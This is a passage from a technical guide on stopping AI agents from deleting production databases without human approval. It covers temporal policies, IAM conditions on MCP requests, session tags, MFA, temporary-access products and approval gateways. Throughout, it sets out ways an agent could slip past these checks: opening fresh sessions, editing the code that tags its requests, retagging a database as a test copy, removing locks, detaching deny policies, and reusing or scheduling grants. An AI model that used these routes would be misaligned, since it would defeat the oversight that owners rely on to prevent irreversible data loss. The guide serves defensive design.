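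When the history is lost, a rule that requires an earlier event generally fails closed, while a rule that forbids something because of earlier events fails open. The hourly limit on deleted records, the rule against concurrent deletions and the one-hour ban after a refusal all fail open. AWS says that a limit within one session isn't a security control against a caller who chooses the session ID.

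The risk is smaller if the agent runs inside AgentCore's hosting service and the application starts the session. AWS then carries the ID in a signed token that the agent can't alter. But an agent that holds credentials for calling the gateway directly could still open a new session.

The limit on deleted records needs another change. The OPA policy counted the record IDs in the list, but in AWS's examples, `sum` adds up a numeric argument, so the deletion tool would need an argument that gives the number of records. The model would write that number, so the tool should reject the call if it differs from the number of IDs in the list.

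AWS documents several other limits:

- A policy engine can have 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators.
- A condition can look back at most 24 hours, which is ample for a 30-minute approval but not for a change that an engineer approves on Friday for Monday.
- Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the active sessions, so any approvals in them are lost and the agent has to ask again.
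- The gateway and all its tools must be in the same AWS account and region. An organisation that keeps production in a separate account has to plan for this.
- A response event appears shortly after the tool finishes. An agent that tries the deletion immediately after receiving approval may get a denial and should wait before retrying.

AWS's sources also differ on what happens to a request without a session ID. The documentation says the request fails with an error if the engine has a temporal policy, while the banking tutorial says the gateway generates an ID. The deletion rule would block the call in both cases, because the call's history would contain no approval.

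Outside AgentCore, Dogwood isn't ready for production use. AWS published it under an open-source licence, but InfoQ reports that its interpreter is only for exploring and testing the language. To run Dogwood itself, an organisation would have to build a reliable event log with trusted timestamps and authenticated events. Policies with temporal conditions also lose the formal analysis that Cedar supports.

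For sign-off by a second person, an interceptor with an approval store is the better fit. Tom can approve under his own login, the store can mark the approval as used before the deletion starts, and neither depends on the agent's session. Dogwood is more useful for requirements about the agent's own earlier actions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* lists recorded human approval as one use among several, alongside fixed sequences of steps and spending limits. For `orders-prod`, a Dogwood rule could forbid deletion unless the agent has made a backup in the last hour:

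```
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Db___create_snapshot"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.database: context.input.database,
    output.status: "available"
  }
}
```

The agent produces this event itself, which is acceptable here because the rule checks whether the backup exists, not whether anyone approved the deletion.

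## Cloud access conditions that separate agents from people

The cloud platform's own IAM checks a deletion that an agent sends from a shell, whereas a gateway, pipeline or webhook does not. IAM can apply stricter rules to agents than to people if something in the request distinguishes them.

### How AWS decides

The AWS service that receives a request first assembles a description of it. Like a Cedar request, it consists of a principal, an action, a resource and further facts, according to AWS's *Can I do that with policy?*. IAM then compares the description with several kinds of policy:

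- An identity policy grants permissions to a user or a role. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on for a limited time.
- A permission boundary sets the most that one role can do.
- A session policy sets the most that a program can do during one use of a role.
- A service control policy sets the most that anyone in an account, or in a group of accounts, can do.

Only the first kind grants anything here. The other three set limits, so in simplified form:

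```
allowed = an identity policy allows the request
          and every limit that applies allows it
          and no policy denies it
```

According to AWS's *Processing the request context*, an explicit deny in any of these policies overrides an allow, as `forbid` does in Cedar.

A service control policy is a good place for a deny rule that protects `orders-prod`, because a central team controls the policy. But it affects only an organisation's member accounts, as AWS explains in its guide to condition keys, so it wouldn't protect a database in the management account, which administers the organisation.

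### Marking requests that come through MCP

At its 2025 conference, AWS launched MCP servers that it runs for its customers. Through one of these, the AWS MCP Server, an agent can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, including database deletion if its credentials permit it. AWS says on its security blog that these servers add two condition keys to each request before forwarding it:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any AWS-managed MCP server.
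- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

AWS adds the keys itself, so the caller can't forge them. This policy uses the first key to protect `orders-prod`:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "ProtectOrdersProdFromMCP",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:ModifyDBInstance"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:orders-prod",
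    "Condition": {
      "Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The rule includes the second action because an agent could otherwise switch off deletion protection. RDS, Amazon's database service, has no condition key for that setting, so the rule has to block every modification of `orders-prod` through these servers, including harmless ones. The database's backups need a separate statement because AWS identifies an automated backup by its own ID instead of the database's name.

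The result depends on the route that the request takes:

| Request to delete `orders-prod` | `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | Does the deny apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, through the AWS MCP Server | true | Yes |
| Agent, through an MCP server the organisation runs | absent | No |
| Agent, from a command shell | absent | No |
| Engineer, from a command shell | absent | No |

The keys record only the route a request takes, although AWS describes them as a way to distinguish AI actions from human ones. If the agent uses the engineer's credentials, IAM receives the same information in the last two rows. The deny is still useful because it blocks one route without hindering the engineer, but the organisation needs other controls for routes the keys don't mark.

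An organisation that runs its own MCP server has to mark the requests itself. AWS recommends that the server attach a session tag, a label that lasts as long as the session, when it takes on a role:

```python
sts.assume_role(
    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/maintenance-tools",
    RoleSessionName="maintenance-agent",
    Tags=[{"Key": "AccessType", "Value": "AI"}],
)
```

A server can tag its session when it assumes a role, and a deny statement can test whether `aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType` equals "AI". Because the server sets the tag itself, this control works only if nobody has altered the server's code. An agent that runs on the same machine and can edit the server's files can remove the line that adds the tag.

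AWS also offers a source identity, a name that a program sets when it takes on a role. Nobody can change it afterwards, and it carries over if the program uses that session to take on another role. An administrator can limit a role to callers with an approved source identity. In AWS's example, only sessions marked "Saanvi" or "Diego" can take on a role named `CriticalRole`.

### Why IAM can't check the final snapshot

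An organisation might want to refuse only deletions that skip the final snapshot, but IAM can't make this distinction. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* shows that a rule for `DeleteDBInstance` can test the database's tags, engine, size, encryption and a few similar properties, but not whether the caller asked to skip the snapshot.

A condition can check only the facts that the service publishes for that action, even if the request contains many more. According to AWS, an IAM condition can't stop someone from opening a network port to the whole internet, because the service doesn't publish the port or the address range. It also can't limit the memory of a new Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. For cases like these, AWS suggests tools that detect a bad setting afterwards and can reverse it. That works for an open port, but a deletion without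 a backup may be impossible to reverse.

Key names can also be misleading. `rds:DatabaseName` refers to a database inside the server that RDS manages. The deletion request identifies the server itself, `orders-prod`, so the policy above puts that identifier in the `Resource` line instead of using this key.

AWS also lists `rds:CreateDBSnapshot` among the permissions for the deletion operation, presumably because RDS needs it to make the final snapshot. If so, an agent that can delete databases but can't create snapshots might be able to delete a database only by skipping the final snapshot. Administrators should test for this when they trim an agent's permissions.

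To treat the two kinds of deletion differently, the organisation has to check the argument earlier, for example at a gateway where OPA or Cedar can read it. IAM can then act as a coarser second check that blocks both kinds.

### When a key is missing

Many keys are present only in some requests, so anyone writing a rule has to know how IAM treats a missing key. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, when a key is absent, a condition that requires a match is generally false, and one that requires a mismatch is generally true. Adding `IfExists` to an operator makes the condition true whenever the key is absent.

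| Operator | Result if the key is absent | Effect in an allow | Effect in a deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals`, `Bool` | False | Doesn't allow | Doesn't deny |
| `StringNotEquals` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `StringEqualsIfExists`, `BoolIfExists` | True | Allows | Denies |

In Rego, by contrast, a "not equal" comparison with a missing value doesn't match. Translating a deny rule word for word between the two languages can therefore reverse its effect on incomplete requests.

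AWS has published two versions of a sample policy that show how much this matters. Both deal with EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, and both allow EKS operations through the EKS MCP server. The first version also contains this deny:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

AWS named the statement `DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP`, which suggests that it should affect only other MCP servers. But when an engineer calls EKS directly, the key is absent and the condition is true, so IAM denies the call. The second version adds a test that the request came through an MCP server at all:

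```json
"Condition": {
  "Bool": {
    "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"
  },
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Both conditions must be true for this deny to apply. On a direct call the first is false, so the deny has no effect.

| EKS request | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Through the EKS MCP server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Through the AWS MCP Server | Denied | Denied |
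| Directly, by an engineer | Denied | Allowed if another policy permits it |
| Directly, from an agent's shell | Denied | Allowed if another policy permits it |

If a central team put the first version's deny into a service control policy, every engineer and deployment pipeline in the affected accounts would lose the ability to manage EKS directly. But the first version also blocks calls from the agent's shell, which the second allows. Neither version can block the agent's direct calls while allowing the engineer's, because both check only the route a call takes.

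### Deny rules that have no effect

A rule that denies too much is easy to notice because people complain. A deny that never applies can stay in place for months.

AWS used to have separate permissions for its MCP server: `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. AWS now warns in its troubleshooting guide that rules using these actions no longer have an effect. An organisation that denied `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` to keep agents from changing anything has lost that protection, even though the rule is still in its policy.

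AWS's suggested replacement denies all actions, including reads, when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. The new keys don't distinguish read-only tools from others, so an administrator who wants agents to keep read access has to list the forbidden actions individually.

A small mistake in a value can have the same result. AWS's *IAM Conditions*, a workshop exercise, asks participants to block deletions of stored files with this condition:

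```json
"StringEquals": {"aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "true"}
```

According to AWS's security blog, this key holds the name of a server, so it should never equal "true" and the deny should never apply. The exercise tells participants to test the rule by asking the agent to delete a file, which would reveal the problem. But its automatic check requires only a policy that contains one of the two keys, so a participant could pass with a rule that blocks nothing.

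In the exercise, the agent also creates the policy and attaches it to the participant's role. An agent with permission to do that can probably also detach the policy or replace it with a weaker one. For `orders-prod`, the agent's credentials should not allow changes to IAM policies, and the deny should be set somewhere the agent can't edit, such as a service control policy.

### Reserving deletion for people

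The rules above look for signs of an agent, so they miss agents that carry no mark. The organisation can instead look for signs of a person, and deny deletion to everyone else:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyPeopleDeleteDatabases",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalTag/CallerType": "person",
      "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "test"
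    }
  }
}
```

The deny applies if the caller isn't tagged as a person and the database isn't tagged as a test copy. A missing tag counts as a mismatch, so IAM also denies the deletion if someone forgets to tag a new agent's role or if nobody has tagged the database. The rule covers requests from the agent's shell too, because the tag is attached to the role the agent uses, however it sends the request.

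The rule depends on accurate tags. An agent with permission to change database tags could mark `orders-prod` as a test copy and then delete it, much like the Kubernetes agent that adds its own approval label. The organisation has to deny agents `rds:AddTagsToResource` and `rds:RemoveTagsFromResource` on production databases, and control who can put the "person" tag on a role or session.

An agent must also have its own role. Coding assistants often run with the credentials of the engineer who started them. If Maria's role has the "person" tag, so does every request the assistant sends with her credentials. Combining this rule with the earlier deny on MCP requests would stop the assistant from deleting `orders-prod` through an AWS-managed server, but the assistant could still delete it from a shell.

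AWS advises organisations to create narrower roles for agents and direct developers to use them, which works only if the developers cooperate. A permission boundary on Maria's own role would limit the assistant whether or not she cooperated, but it would also limit Maria in the same way.

### What multi-factor authentication proves

For dangerous actions, some organisations require multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which the user gives a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An agent normally can't supply the code, so this might look like human sign-off.

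IAM has two condition keys for multi-factor authentication (MFA). `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` records whether the caller used MFA to obtain the temporary credentials, and `aws:MultiFactorAuthAge` gives the number of seconds since then. AWS classes both as properties of the session at the time it began, so every request in the session carries the result of the same sign-in.

Suppose Maria signs in with a code at 13:30 and starts an agent that uses her session. When the agent asks to delete `orders-prod` at 14:20, the first key is still true, although Maria may not know about the request. The second key is 3,000, so a rule that refuses anything over 1,800 seconds would stop the deletion. If she had signed in at 14:05, the value would be 900 and the rule would allow the deletion without her approval, because the 30-minute limit runs from her sign-in.

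An MFA condition therefore proves only that somebody with the right device was present when the session began, not that they saw the deletion or agreed to it. That person is also likely to be the requester, while the second demand is for someone else's approval. The proof isn't limited to one action either, so the agent could delete ten databases on one sign-in.

MFA can still keep out an agent that runs on a server under its own role, with nobody there to enter a code. But the rule has to handle missing keys correctly. AWS warns against this condition in a deny:

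```json
"Bool": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent": "false"}
```

Requests signed with long-term access keys don't include the MFA condition key, so the condition is false and the deny doesn't apply. The deny wouldn't block an agent that finds an old access key in a configuration file. AWS recommends `BoolIfExists` instead, which also denies requests without the MFA condition key.

That version can also block legitimate users. The MFA keys are also absent for federated identities, meaning people who sign in to AWS through their company's own login system, even if that system required a code. The company's system can pass the sign-in method to AWS as a session tag, which a rule can test.

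Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 AWS updated the server to support OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act for a user. A user can now authorise an agent through the browser. AWS says that this gives the agent no additional AWS permissions and that the organisation's existing policies still apply.

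But if Maria could already delete `orders-prod`, authorising the agent lets it try to do so on her behalf, even though she approved only the connection and not any particular deletion. An OAuth connection also doesn't show that a person was present, because AWS offers a non-interactive form in which an agent uses existing credentials without a browser.

### Why a condition can't ask for approval

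AWS's security blog suggests letting everyone read, requiring approval when an agent writes, and denying all deletions by agents. IAM conditions can implement the read and deletion rules but not the approval rule, because IAM can't hold a request until it's approved.

A condition can allow only people to delete `orders-prod`, or only a role used by a program that has already checked an approval. If only people can delete it, the agent's next request will be denied even if Tom has approved the deletion. Tom would have to delete the database himself, or somebody would have to change the agent's permissions, for example by granting temporary access.

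If such deletions are rare, the simplest solution may be for Tom to delete the database himself. The agent can prepare the command and explain why the database is no longer needed. But Tom's work then gets no second check, and he could mistype the name or forget the snapshot.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud also has both allow and deny policies. Allow policies can include conditions on the resource, its tags or the time of the request. Deny policies override allow policies and can exempt named users or groups. For example, an organisation could deny database deletion to everyone except its database owners. This rule would also apply to commands an agent runs in a shell, if the agent has its own identity.

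Google began offering its own managed MCP servers in December 2025. Administrators can write a deny policy on the permission to call MCP tools, with a condition that tests whether the tool is read-only:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The second argument, `false`, is the default if the attribute is missing. A tool without a label is therefore treated as able to make changes, and the policy denies it. Because this default is written in the rule itself, the handling of missing values is easier to see than in AWS. These servers were still new in early 2026, so an administrator should confirm the attribute's name and test the rule before relying on it.

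The test is useful for an agent that should only read, and AWS's two keys offer no equivalent. However, it doesn't distinguish a small edit from a database deletion. It also applies only to calls to the MCP server, so blocking deletions by an agent that uses Google's command-line program requires a deny on the deletion permission itself.

### Azure

Microsoft's Azure has three relevant controls, and they differ mainly in whether they consider the caller.

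Azure can attach conditions to a role assignment, which grants a role to a user or program. These conditions can compare attributes of the caller, the resource and the request. As of early 2026, however, conditions on data access were largely limited to Azure's file and message storage. They could restrict which stored files an agent deletes, but not whether it deletes a managed database.

Azure Policy, which checks resources against an organisation's rules, has an effect named `denyAction` that blocks deletion requests. A rule can cover every database with the tag `environment: production`. The rule applies regardless of who the caller is, so it blocks Maria and Tom as well as the agent. To delete a protected database, someone has to change the policy, exempt the database or change its tag. As on AWS, the agent must not be able to edit that tag.

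A resource lock does the same for one resource or a group of them. A "delete" lock permits changes but blocks deletion, and a "read-only" lock blocks both. The lock applies to all users, including administrators, until someone removes it. Azure's Owner role includes permission to remove locks, so an agent with that role could unlock `orders-prod` and then delete it. Locks also cover only operations on the resource itself, so an agent that can log in to the database could still empty every table.

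| Control | Can treat agents and people differently | Can block deletion of a managed database |
|---|---|---|
| AWS deny with conditions | Yes, by role, tag or MCP route | Yes |
| Google Cloud deny policy | Yes, by identity or MCP tool call | Yes |
| Azure role assignment conditions | Yes, by the caller's attributes | No |
| Azure Policy `denyAction` | No | Yes |
| Azure resource lock | No | Yes |

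An organisation could use a lock as a crude form of sign-off by giving only Tom permission to remove it. When the agent asks to delete `orders-prod`, Tom reviews the request and removes the lock. The agent can't proceed without this decision by a second person. But the lock doesn't record the arguments Tom read, so the agent could request a deletion with a final snapshot and then delete the database without one. While the lock is off, anyone else with permission to delete the database could also do so before the agent does. And if the agent never sends the deletion, the database stays unprotected until somebody remembers to put the lock back.

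## Temporary access and two-person approval in the cloud platforms

Temporary access ends automatically, unlike the removal of a resource lock. An identity with no standing permission requests a role, an approver grants it, and the platform revokes it when the time is up.

This works only if the agent has lost its old permissions, because an agent that can already delete databases doesn't need to request the role. AWS's *Setting up just-in-time access with Systems Manager* warns that turning on the feature doesn't change existing IAM policies, so an administrator has to remove the permission that lets users connect without requesting access. The other products below need the same step.

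### Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management

Microsoft Entra is the identity system behind Azure, and Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is its feature for temporary roles. For a deletion of `orders-prod`, it would work like this:

1. An administrator makes Maria eligible for a role that can delete the database, and names the people who must approve its use.
2. Maria asks to activate the role and gives a reason and a duration.
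3. PIM emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to answer. The organisation can't change that limit.
4. Tom approves, and Maria's role becomes active.
5. The role lapses at the end of the period.

Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* recommends at least two approvers for each role, but only to spread the work. Any one of them can approve or deny a request alone, as Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight* explains. PIM doesn't let people approve their own requests. Service principals, the identities that programs use, can't approve any requests, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*.

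As of early 2026, service principals couldn't activate a role either. An administrator could assign a role to a service principal for a limited time, but that skips the approval step. Maria would therefore have to activate the role herself and let the agent use her login, which would also let it do everything else she is allowed to do. The one benefit is that Maria becomes the requester, so the ban on self-approval prevents her from approving the request.

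An administrator can set a role's maximum activation time to between 1 and 24 hours. Maria may request less time, but the organisation can't set the maximum to 30 minutes. The role's scope can be limited to a single database, and a custom role can exclude nearly all permissions except deletion.

### Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager

Google's equivalent, Privileged Access Manager (PAM), does accept requests from an agent's own identity, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*. An administrator first creates an entitlement, which sets out who may request which roles, for how long and with whose approval. In the format that Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* gives, one for `orders-prod` might be:

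```yaml
privilegedAccess:
  gcpIamAccess:
    resourceType: cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/Project
    resource: //cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects/shop-prod
    roleBindings:
    - role: projects/shop-prod/roles/databaseDeleter
      conditionExpression: >-
        resource.name == "projects/shop-prod/instances/orders-prod"
maxRequestDuration: 1800s
eligibleUsers:
- principals:
  - serviceAccount:maintenance-agent@shop-prod.iam.gserviceaccount.com
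approvalWorkflow:
  manualApprovals:
    requireApproverJustification: true
    steps:
    - approvalsNeeded: 2
      approvers:
      - principals:
        - group:database-owners@example.com
requesterJustificationConfig:
  unstructured: {}
```

The condition limits the role to one database. The duration, 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), is the lowest cap Google accepts, and the highest is seven days. A requester can narrow a broader entitlement to named resources, but that feature is in preview and works only if the requester uses it. It is safer for the administrator to write the limit into the entitlement.

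The agent then requests a grant, and PAM notifies the approvers. The request ends if any approver denies it and expires if nobody decides within 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*. Once the request has the approvals it needs, PAM adds the role to the project's access policy with a time limit.

PAM doesn't let anyone approve their own request, but here the agent is the requester, so Maria could still approve it. Requiring two approvals solves this, as it did for Terraform plans. Google documents multiple approvals alongside a preview feature for customers of its higher security tiers, so an organisation should check that its subscription includes multiple approvals.

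Google also suggests using agent identities, rather than people, to approve requests automatically after checking a ticket. Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* shows that this is off by default, but a project can override the setting it inherits from the organisation. With automated approvers on the list, a grant could receive two approvals without any person seeing it. An entitlement can also activate without any approval, and Google recommends letting agents "self-elevate" this way for automated tasks.

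The time limit also doesn't control when access begins. It runs from activation, which a requester can schedule up to seven days ahead. If Tom approves such a request on Monday, the agent could receive the permission the following Sunday. Approvers should refuse scheduled grants for destructive roles.

PAM also doesn't restrict administrators. Creating an entitlement requires permission to change the project's access policy, and anyone with that permission can give themselves the role directly.

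### AWS's options

AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* offers a choice between partner products and TEAM, a free application that the customer has to run and maintain.

AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes the steps in TEAM. The requester signs in to a web page, picks one account and one permission set (a bundle of permissions), and enters a start time, a duration, a ticket number and a reason. TEAM records the ticket number without checking it. A member of the account's approver group then accepts or rejects the request, and nobody can decide their own request. After approval, TEAM links the permission set to the requester for the requested duration.

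Requesters must be users in IAM Identity Center, the AWS service through which employees sign in, so the agent can't request access under its own role. Maria would make the request, then copy the temporary credentials from the web page to the agent. AWS's activity log would record the deletion as hers.

A custom permission set can allow only the deletion of `orders-prod`. However, TEAM assigns approvers by account, regardless of the permission set, so a colleague added to approve server restarts could also approve deleting the database.

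AWS's other candidate, just-in-time node access, controls logins to servers. It has no effect on a request to delete an RDS database, though it would help if the agent needed to log in to a server that holds database credentials. AWS's *Create manual approval policies for just-in-time node access* specifies an access window of 1 to 336 hours and up to five levels of approvers. Approvers can include IAM roles, so a program using such a role could approve access.

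AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* describes another option for agents supplied by an outside company. The vendor requests limited permissions, someone in the customer's organisation approves the request, and the permissions later expire. AWS designed this mainly for setting up products, so it is not well suited to deletions.

| | Entra PIM | Google PAM | AWS TEAM | AWS node access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
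| Can the agent's own identity ask? | No | Yes | No | AWS describes it for federated users |
| Who may approve? | Named people | Named people, and programs if enabled | The account's approver group | Named people and IAM roles |
| Shortest limit an administrator can enforce | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour, the shortest session | 1 hour |
| Narrowest scope | One resource | One resource, where the service supports it | One account, with custom permissions | Servers with a given tag |

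### 3,600 actions on one approval

The main weakness of temporary access is that the approver agrees to a role and never sees the calls that follow. An agent making one call a second can take 3,600 actions under a single 60-minute role.

How much damage those calls can do depends on what the role covers. Suppose the agent makes *r* calls a second for *T* seconds, each call can delete one database, and the role covers *K* databases. Then:

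```
databases lost ≤ min(r × T, K)
```

Take an organisation with 200 databases, 12 of them in its production account, and an agent that makes one call a second:

| Approved role | Calls possible | Most databases lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, every database | 3,600 | 200 |
| 30 minutes, every database | 1,800 | 200 |
| 30 minutes, production account | 1,800 | 12 |
| 30 minutes, `orders-prod` only | 1,800 | 1 |

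Halving the length of the grant makes no difference here, because the agent needs only 200 seconds to delete everything and no administrator can enforce a grant that short in any of these products. A narrow role limits the loss however long the grant lasts.

The length of a grant matters more when the role covers a huge number of small resources. If each call deletes one customer record from a table of millions, cutting the grant from 60 to 30 minutes halves the possible loss. A shorter grant also makes the agent less likely to still have the permission when it moves on to another task.

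Even the narrowest role in the table doesn't cover the arguments, so the agent could still skip the final snapshot.

### How long a revocation takes

Suppose Tom approves a broad role at 14:20 and notices at 14:25 that the agent is deleting the wrong databases. Google Cloud's *Revoke grants in Privileged Access Manager* explains that someone with the right permission can revoke one grant or every grant under an entitlement. But according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes 2 minutes to take effect and can take 7 minutes or longer. At one call a second, the agent could make another 120 calls in 2 minutes, or 420 in 7.

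Some organisations build their own temporary access by adding an identity to a privileged group and removing it later. Google says that group membership changes typically need several minutes to take effect but can need hours, and that removals are generally slower than additions.

In TEAM, revoking access prevents new sessions but may leave existing ones running until their credentials expire, according to AWS's *Solution workflow*. The default session length is 1 hour. If the agent's session began at 14:24, it could continue until 15:24, almost an hour after Tom revoked access. Similarly, a session that starts in the last minute of a 30-minute window can extend access to nearly 90 minutes. An administrator who can't wait can add a deny policy, which IAM also applies to open sessions.

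Server logins also have this problem. AWS's *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager* (2026) warns that the service doesn't end sessions when the access window closes, so administrators need to set a maximum session length. Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* says that an application that caches a user's role may keep granting access after the role has ended.

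Revocation can stop a long series of deletions partway, but it won't save `orders-prod`, because the agent needs only one call.

### AWS multi-party approval

The second way to involve a person is to attach the approval to the resource, so that having the right role isn't enough. AWS multi-party approval does this for certain operations. AWS first checks that the requester has the necessary IAM permission (AWS, *How Multi-party approval works*), then holds the operation until enough members of an approval team agree (AWS, *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*). IAM conditions can't hold an operation while it waits for approval.

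AWS's Multi-party approval doesn't cover database deletion, though it would suit `orders-prod` very well if it did. It applies only to a predefined list of operations, and customers can't add their own (AWS, *What is Multi-party approval?*, 2026). In April, AWS extended it to importing root certificates into its payment cryptography service, where two or more people must approve the import (AWS, 2026). That doesn't help with a database, and the better-known integration with AWS Backup doesn't either, at least not in the way its name suggests.

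The backup integration applies to logically air-gapped vaults, which keep backups isolated from the account that made them. According to AWS, it is meant to give an organisation access to its backups when an accident or attack has made the account inaccessible. The team therefore approves the recovery of data, not its deletion. The vault's lock prevents anyone from deleting a backup before its retention period ends, whatever permissions the caller has.

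If the vault supports the database's type, that lock may be more useful for `orders-prod` than another approval step, because it still works when a tired reviewer approves the wrong request. If the company copies the database to the vault at 02:00 every night and the agent deletes the original at 14:30 without taking a snapshot, the company loses 12.5 hours of orders instead of all of them.

The approval team can block recovery, though. If a restore needs two approvals from a team of three and two members have left the company, the remaining member can't authorise it alone. AWS marks approvers as inactive if they miss two or more requests or their account is disabled, so someone should check the approvers' status regularly.

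AWS doesn't let an administrator change or delete the team without the team's approval. But until February, an administrator of IAM Identity Center could reset the approvers' credentials and vote in their place. AWS now emails each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within 10 minutes to vote (AWS, 2026). An attacker who controlled both the sign-in system and the approvers' email could presumably still cast their votes.

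### Azure's Resource Guard

Azure Backup protects backups with a Resource Guard, a separate object that an administrator links to one or more backup vaults. As of early 2026, it covered operations such as deleting backups, shortening how long the vault keeps them and weakening the vault's backup policy. The guard's owner can exempt some protected operations, but not turning off soft delete (which keeps deleted backups recoverable for a while) or unlinking the guard.

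When someone attempts a protected operation, Azure checks that they have permission on both the vault and the guard. The setup is intended to require two people, a backup administrator who controls the vault and a security administrator who owns the guard. The backup administrator asks the security administrator for temporary access to the guard, usually through PIM.

However, the guard checks only whether the caller has the permission, not how many people approved the action, so one person who controls both objects can delete the backups or remove the protection alone. Putting the guard in a separate Azure subscription helps, but a global administrator can take control of every subscription in the same tenant (the organisation's Entra directory). Putting it in a different tenant with different administrators prevents this.

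Temporary access to the guard has the same weakness as PIM. If Tom gives Maria an hour's access so she can delete one old backup, an agent using her login can delete other backups in any vault linked to that guard.

The guard covers only backups in Azure Backup, not the database itself. It doesn't cover Azure SQL Database's automatic backups, for instance, because the service keeps them elsewhere.

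### MFA delete in S3

Amazon's file storage service, S3, has a much older protection called MFA delete. In buckets that keep earlier versions of each file, it requires a current code from an authentication device to permanently delete a version or change whether the bucket keeps versions. An ordinary deletion needs no code, because it only hides the file and leaves the earlier versions in place.

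Only the account's root user, the original login with full control, can switch MFA delete on or off. Anyone who holds that login and its MFA device can do so without a second person's approval.

The code is a stronger check than the sign-in conditions in IAM because it is sent with the deletion request itself, but it isn't tied to what the request contains. A person could read out a code to remove one temporary file, and the API caller could use it to delete a backup instead. A single S3 request can remove up to 1,000 file versions.

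RDS keeps its own backups in storage that customers can't manage through S3, so MFA delete would protect only copies of `orders-prod` that the organisation had exported to a bucket.

| Protection | Operations it covers | People needed | Can one administrator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval for vaults | Access to backups for recovery | The team's threshold | Not by changing or deleting the team |
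| Azure Resource Guard | Deleting or weakening backups | Two, if different people control vault and guard | Only if they control both |
| S3 MFA delete | Permanently deleting file versions, changing versioning | One | Yes, the root user with the device |

### The five demands

The first three rows below are about deleting `orders-prod`, assuming that only the temporary role permits it. The last two are about deleting its backups. Multi-party approval is not in the table because it covers neither deletion.

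| Control | Recognises the deletion | Second person | This target and these arguments only | Expires after 30 minutes | Works once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra PIM | Yes | Yes, if Maria is the requester | Target only | Only if the requester chooses it | No |
| Google PAM | Yes | Yes, with two human approvals | Target only | Yes, unless scheduled for later | No |
| AWS TEAM | Yes | Yes, if Maria is the requester | Target only | No | No |
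| Azure Resource Guard | In Azure Backup only | Yes, if someone else owns the guard | No | Only if the requester chooses it | No |
| S3 MFA delete | Exported copies only | No | No | Yes, codes change within a minute | Up to 1,000 versions per request |

Google PAM comes closest for the database itself. The organisation would still have to give the agent a locked-down role, keep programs off the approver list and accept that approval doesn't cover the final snapshot. The agent could also reuse the grant until it ended, so it could delete a restored copy with the same name.

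## Tying an approval to one exact action

An approval for temporary access covers a role rather than a single call. To approve one exact call, the organisation needs a system that stores the call, collects a person's answer and later checks that the answer belongs to that call.

### From hold to execution

With a gateway in front of the database tools, the deletion of `orders-prod` goes through these steps:

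1. At 14:00 the policy engine returns a hold. The gateway freezes the call by storing it where the agent can't write, and tells the agent only that approval is pending.
2. The gateway sends the frozen call to an approval service, which notifies the database owners. The agent has no credentials for this service or for the channel through which the owners answer.
3. Tom signs in, reads the call and approves it at 14:20.
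4. The gateway checks his approval against the frozen call and evaluates the policy again.
5. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the frozen call.

If nobody answers by a deadline, the gateway refuses the call. This deadline is separate from the 30-minute limit, which applies only after Tom approves. The gateway must also ignore any answer that arrives after the deadline. Otherwise Tom could open an old message on Monday and approve a deletion that Maria gave up on the previous Friday.

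Some toolkits pause inside the agent's own program instead. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run that needs approval stops and returns the pending calls and a state that the application can store and resume later. OpenAI's sample code then approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone, so a developer who copies it will have runs that pause but continue without human sign-off. The stored state must also be protected from the agent, which could otherwise change the arguments after Tom has approved them.

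For agents that act by writing code, the system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* pauses when it finds a sensitive tool in the generated code. But if the line is `delete_database(candidates[0])`, the target depends on a list that may change while the reviewer is reading. The approval has to cover the value that reaches the tool as well as the code that computes it.

### AWS's patterns for waiting

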